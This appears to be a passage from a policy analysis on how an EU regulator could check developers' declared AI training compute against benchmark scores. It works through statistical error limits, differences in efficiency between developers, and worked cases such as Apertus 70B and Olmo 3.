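log(implied ÷ declared) = log *u* + (*g* − *ĝ*) × *t* + *d* + *e*

- *u* is the factor of under-reporting, which is 1 for an honest developer.
- *g* is the logarithm of the true yearly gain, *ĝ* is the logarithm of the gain the checker assumed, and *t* is the age of the curve in years.
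- *d* is the efficiency of this developer and this model compared with the average for their date.
- *e* is the error in the fitted curve and in the measured scores.

The checker wants to know *u* but can observe only the total. The rate error compounds over time, so a rate that is wrong by a factor of two a year produces an error of a factor of two after one year and four after two. The other terms don't grow just because the curve gets older.

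### A worked false-alarm limit

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, can illustrate how large the rate error might be. Its ends are each a factor of five from ten, so a bell curve in the logarithm fits the interval.

An 80% interval on a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle. Here that distance is a factor of five in compute, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.70, so one standard deviation is 0.70 ÷ 1.28 = 0.55, or a factor of about 3.5. After two years the standard deviation doubles to 1.09, or a factor of about 12.

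A checker who is willing to question 5% of honest developers sets the limit 1.645 standard deviations above the corrected curve.

| Age of the curve | One standard deviation | Limit for 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 6.6 times | 22 times |
| 2 years | 12 times | 62 times |

These limits apply after the correction for drift. With the uncorrected two-year-old curve, the checker would not question a declared figure until the implied compute was about 6,200 times as large.

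The limit is also well below the understatement that the check would reliably catch. With a one-year-old curve, a developer who declares an eighth of the true compute has only an even chance of being questioned. For the check to catch a developer four times out of five, the understatement would have to be about 23-fold with a one-year-old curve and about 500-fold with a two-year-old one.

This illustration takes one researcher's judgement as the true uncertainty and sets the developer's own efficiency and the fitting error to zero. It also assumes that the gain is the same in both years, so any error in the assumed rate counts in full in both. If the errors in the two years were independent, they would partly cancel, and the two-year limit would fall from 62 to about 19.

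A narrower interval gives a much stricter check. The price-based estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 3.22 times a year, has a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The same arithmetic gives limits of 2.1 after one year and 4.4 after two. But Ho's best guess of ten lies outside that interval, and running prices are a poor guide to training compute, so a checker who used the narrow interval would get a stricter test mainly by ignoring the other estimates.

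### Developers differ even on the same day

The regression by Mertens and colleagues can stand in for the December 2024 curve because its last period runs from July 2024 to March 2025. Solving the regression for compute, given an MMLU-Pro score adjusted for guessing, gives the implied compute.

The answer depends heavily on who trained the model. The table shows the compute that the regression's published coefficients imply for an adjusted score of 50% in that last period.

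| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Implied compute at a score of 50% (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small developers | 1 | 7 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The same score implies training compute of about seven times the EU threshold for a small developer, but about one-eighth of it for Microsoft. Microsoft's lead in efficiency is probably due largely to its Phi models, which rely on synthetic text.

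A checker can't simply apply these factors as corrections, because they are unstable. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, DeepSeek's factor was almost the same as Microsoft's. OpenAI's factor is not statistically distinguishable from that of small developers, and some of the compute figures used to calculate it are outside estimates. Giving each developer its own correction would also reward past under-reporting. A company that had always under-reported its compute would look efficient in the regression, and the checker would then expect it to need little compute.

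Even the right correction for each developer would leave the 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. A check with 5% false alarms would then need a limit about 11 times away from the curve, even when the curve is new. Part of the gap reflects post-training. Of the 809 models, 770 trace back to 211 base models, and the study generally gives fine-tuned versions of one base model about the same compute even when their scores differ.

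The variances of independent errors add up, so it is possible to combine these spreads with the uncertainty in the rate:

| Age of the curve | Rate error only | With differences between models | With differences between developers too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 1 | 11 times | 19 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 13 times | 23 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 23 times | 37 times |
| 2 years | 62 times | 120 times | 160 times |

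The last column uses the spread among the ten major developers in the regression. All of these limits are for a single benchmark, and averaging over many benchmarks would lower them, since part of the spread between models is noise or specialisation in one skill. The errors may also overlap, because differences between models are one reason that estimates of the yearly rate are so uncertain. The exact limits are therefore not very reliable. The overall pattern is more reliable, with differences between models the larger source of error until a curve is about two years old, and the yearly rate the larger source after that.

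OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 show how large such differences can be among the biggest companies. According to the Rosetta Stone paper, GPT-5 was released about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with an estimated fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the paper's ability scale, at 2.65 against 2.51. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that difference of 0.14 corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute. A curve with that slope passing exactly through Grok 4 would therefore overestimate GPT-5's training compute by a factor of about 11.

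One month of progress in methods explains almost none of that gap. Even at tenfold a year, methods improve by a factor of only 1.2 in a month. Treating the fivefold saving as a month of progress would give a yearly rate of 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho and colleagues mention this figure to warn against reading their data that way. A reasonable interpretation is that the two companies spent their compute differently. A checker who saw only the scores and a declaration from OpenAI would have had good reason to ask questions, even though the declaration could have been true.

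### The check on an open model

Apertus 70B, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a useful test case because its developers documented its training compute. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and compares the model, before post-training, with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on six language tests. Both Llama models came out in July 2024, so a checker could have used them to fit a curve in December 2024.

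The Llama models also need compute figures. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training text, lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The paper labels this model Llama 3.2, but it is almost certainly Llama 3.1 8B. The six-times rule gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for this model. It gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, assuming Meta trained both on the same text.

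The simplest curve is a straight line through these two models, with score on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other. The table gives the value read from that line for Apertus on each test.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Apertus 70B | Implied compute (FLOP) | Implied ÷ declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 71.6% | 74.4% | 70.6% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.05 |
| WinoGrande | 73.4% | 79.4% | 73.3% | 6.9 × 10^23 | 0.1 |
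| PIQA | 80.1% | 82.3% | 81.9% | 4.3 × 10^24 | 0.6 |
| XCOPA | 61.8% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 60.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% | No usable line | |
| XNLI | 45.3% | 44.3% | 45.3% | No usable line | |
| Average of all six | 65.4% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 |

The check works almost perfectly on the average score. It gives an estimate of 1.2 times the declared compute, so the developer would pass under any reasonable tolerance.

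The individual tests show that this is partly luck. The compute they imply ranges from 3.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 75. Apertus, which its developers designed to be multilingual, does best on XCOPA, a multilingual reasoning test. On HellaSwag and XNLI the larger Llama model scored lower than the smaller one, so the line slopes the wrong way and can't give a compute figure. Leaving those two tests out of the average cuts the implied compute from 8 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

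The average also rises by only about two points when compute increases tenfold, so an error of half a point changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.8. The tests are easy and the two Llama models score almost the same on them. Harder tests would separate the models better.

Correcting for drift makes the estimate less accurate. Apertus appeared about 14 months after Llama 3.1, so if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, its methods should have been 3.4 times as efficient. That correction lowers the estimate to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the developers declared. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the estimate falls to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the declared figure. Apertus seems to have been about as efficient as Llama 3.1 on these tests, despite being newer.

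If the developers had declared only a tenth of their compute, the uncorrected line would have implied 12 times the declared amount, and a checker with a tenfold tolerance would have asked why. Correcting the line at the eight-month rate would have reduced the gap to 3.6 times, within the tolerance. Correcting it at tenfold a year would have made the declaration look slightly too high.

The check is not precise enough to place a second model in the same comparison above or below the legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averages 67.8%, for which the line gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for three smaller Qwen3 models, and if the 32-billion-parameter version used the same amount, the six-times rule gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6, which is close for this kind of check, but the first is above the threshold and the second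 is below it.

### Refreshing a curve

Refitting the curve every six months would remove most of the rate error. The limit due to that error alone would fall from 62 to about 3, and the combined limit for one benchmark from 160 to about 23. The checker would need recent models whose compute is known.

Few developers properly disclose the compute used in a model's final training run. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation for 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models against 24 criteria from an existing transparency index. Only two releases met the criterion for disclosing that compute. Newer releases are not reliably more transparent. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the total score fell in 11 and rose in six. The compute criteria accounted for ten losses and six gains.

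One of those losses was at Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models and publishes far more than most developers. Its OLMo 2 met the criterion for final-training compute, but OLMo 3 did not.

The six-times rule still gives a compute figure for most of the releases, because 37 of the 41 disclosed the size of their training data and anyone can count the parameters of a model with public weights. The figure will be wrong where a developer repeated or skipped part of the data without saying so.

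*Olmo 3* (2025) shows how a checker can test such a figure. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also states that training took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or roughly 40,700 chip-days. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision usually used for training, so at full speed the chips would have done 3.5 × 10^24. The rule's estimate is about 30% of that, which is at the bottom of the 30% to 50% of peak speed that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. The two methods are therefore consistent, which makes the figure a sound reference point.

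Adding a few such models would fix the height of a new curve fairly well. If models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.3, the average of ten has an error of about a factor of 1.6, and the average of 25 about 1.3. These figures hold only if the reference models are typical of the ones under test. This may not be true, because most models with known compute have public weights, while many of those a regulator would want to check do not.

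The European regulator can also use the notifications it receives from developers of models above the threshold. Once these developers have accepted the extra duties, they gain little by understating their training compute, so their figures are safer reference points than those of developers who claim to be just below the threshold. But these models are larger than the ones the check is mainly for, so the checker would have to extend the curve down to smaller models.

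The tests need replacing too, because most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction, as the Rosetta Stone paper notes.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator review the EU's compute threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts, and consider evidence on algorithmic efficiency each time. The regulator could review a reference curve on the same schedule. In the detailed part of their study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, because breakthroughs in efficiency tend to arrive suddenly. Continuous assessment would suit a reference curve better, since twice-yearly reviews could leave the regulator using an outdated curve for up to six months after a change like Chinchilla.

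They also ask whether the regulator could fund its own ablation studies to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger budgets, which can't be done from published scores. At the speed of the Olmo 3 run, a single training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 390 chip-days, or a day and a half on 256 chips. A regulator could afford dozens of these, but a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 1,024 chips for more than a year.

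The gap between those scales matters because some savings grow with compute, and Erben and colleagues call experiments at the frontier prohibitively expensive. A regulator can also test only the methods it knows about, so its own experiments could not cover a new technique until it was published, at the earliest.

### Using a gap to start an inquiry

A large gap is still a reason to ask a developer for an explanation. The AI Office can request documents. An honest developer can answer by showing token counts, chip hours or the source of any synthetic text, so wrongly suspecting one developer does little harm at this stage.

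The number of false alarms still matters. Suppose the AI Office checks 200 models with a threshold that flags 5% of honest developers, and the developers of four models have under-reported their compute by exactly that threshold. The office will question about two of those four and about ten of the 196 honest developers. About five in six inquiries will then concern a true declaration, which is tolerable if the office is only asking for records but not if it is making an accusation.

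A gap is also weaker evidence when the curve is older. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold discrepancy between two of a developer's own estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Under the combined errors in the illustration, a corrected gap of exactly ten from a new curve is about 2.3 times as likely if the developer under-reported tenfold as if the declaration was true. With a two-year-old curve, the ratio is only 1.3. A checker who initially put the probability of such a false declaration at 5% would raise it to about 11% with the new curve and 6% with the old one.

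The tenfold rule, meant for two counts that both start from the developer's records, doesn't suit this check. If it were applied to scores read off a two-year-old curve, even after the correction for drift, 18% of honest developers would be questioned because of the rate error alone, and about 23% with the other errors included.

### A minimum under the best known method

Without guessing the average rate of efficiency gains, a checker can find the documented model that reached each score with the least compute. A developer who declares less compute for the same score has used a better method than any on record, drawn on another model's training through distillation, or made a false declaration.

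This is a better argument than comparing a developer with the average, because ordinary differences in efficiency no longer raise questions. It also needs no formula for progress, as long as the list of documented models is up to date. If the list is old, the minimum falls at the catch-up rate, which is faster than the average rate in most estimates. At Scher's median of 16-fold a year, the minimum would fall by a factor of 256 in two years and become almost useless.

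The argument fails if a developer uses an unpublished method, even when the list is current. If Grok 4 had been the most efficient documented model of its ability in July 2025, its compute would have been the minimum. A month later, an honest declaration for GPT-5 would have been a fifth of that minimum. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep such methods secret, so the published minimum is most likely to be wrong for the most efficient developers.

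A dishonest developer can use the same excuse and attribute missing compute to a secret technique. The AI Office can test this claim better than the public can, because the Act requires developers to document the model's design and training process. Its staff could ask for the method and try it in small runs. If a claimed tenfold saving doesn't appear at 10^22 FLOP, the developer may still say that it appears only at larger scale, and the Office would then need records from the actual run to check.

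### Reading the curve as a measure of ability

A curve fitted in 2024 still gives a model's effective compute, meaning the training compute that 2024 methods would have needed to match the model's test scores. This estimate needs no correction for later gains in algorithmic efficiency, but it is subject to the error of the fit and works only while the tests can separate good models from better ones.

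That is the more useful number when the Commission classifies a model by its capabilities, because the Commission can use it to compare a small new model with the large ones lawmakers had in mind when they chose the threshold. It is not evidence that the developer under-reported its training compute.

Proposals differ on how regulators should respond when models reach a given ability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower a training compute threshold if developers can reach dangerous abilities below it, and that progress could eventually make such training possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the most advanced models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old and harmless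 models.

Lowering the threshold to track a fixed ability would bring back the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2024 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in December 2026 if the compute needed halves every eight months, but only 10^23 if it falls tenfold a year. A regulator would have to choose between those figures using the same evidence that makes the compute check imprecise.
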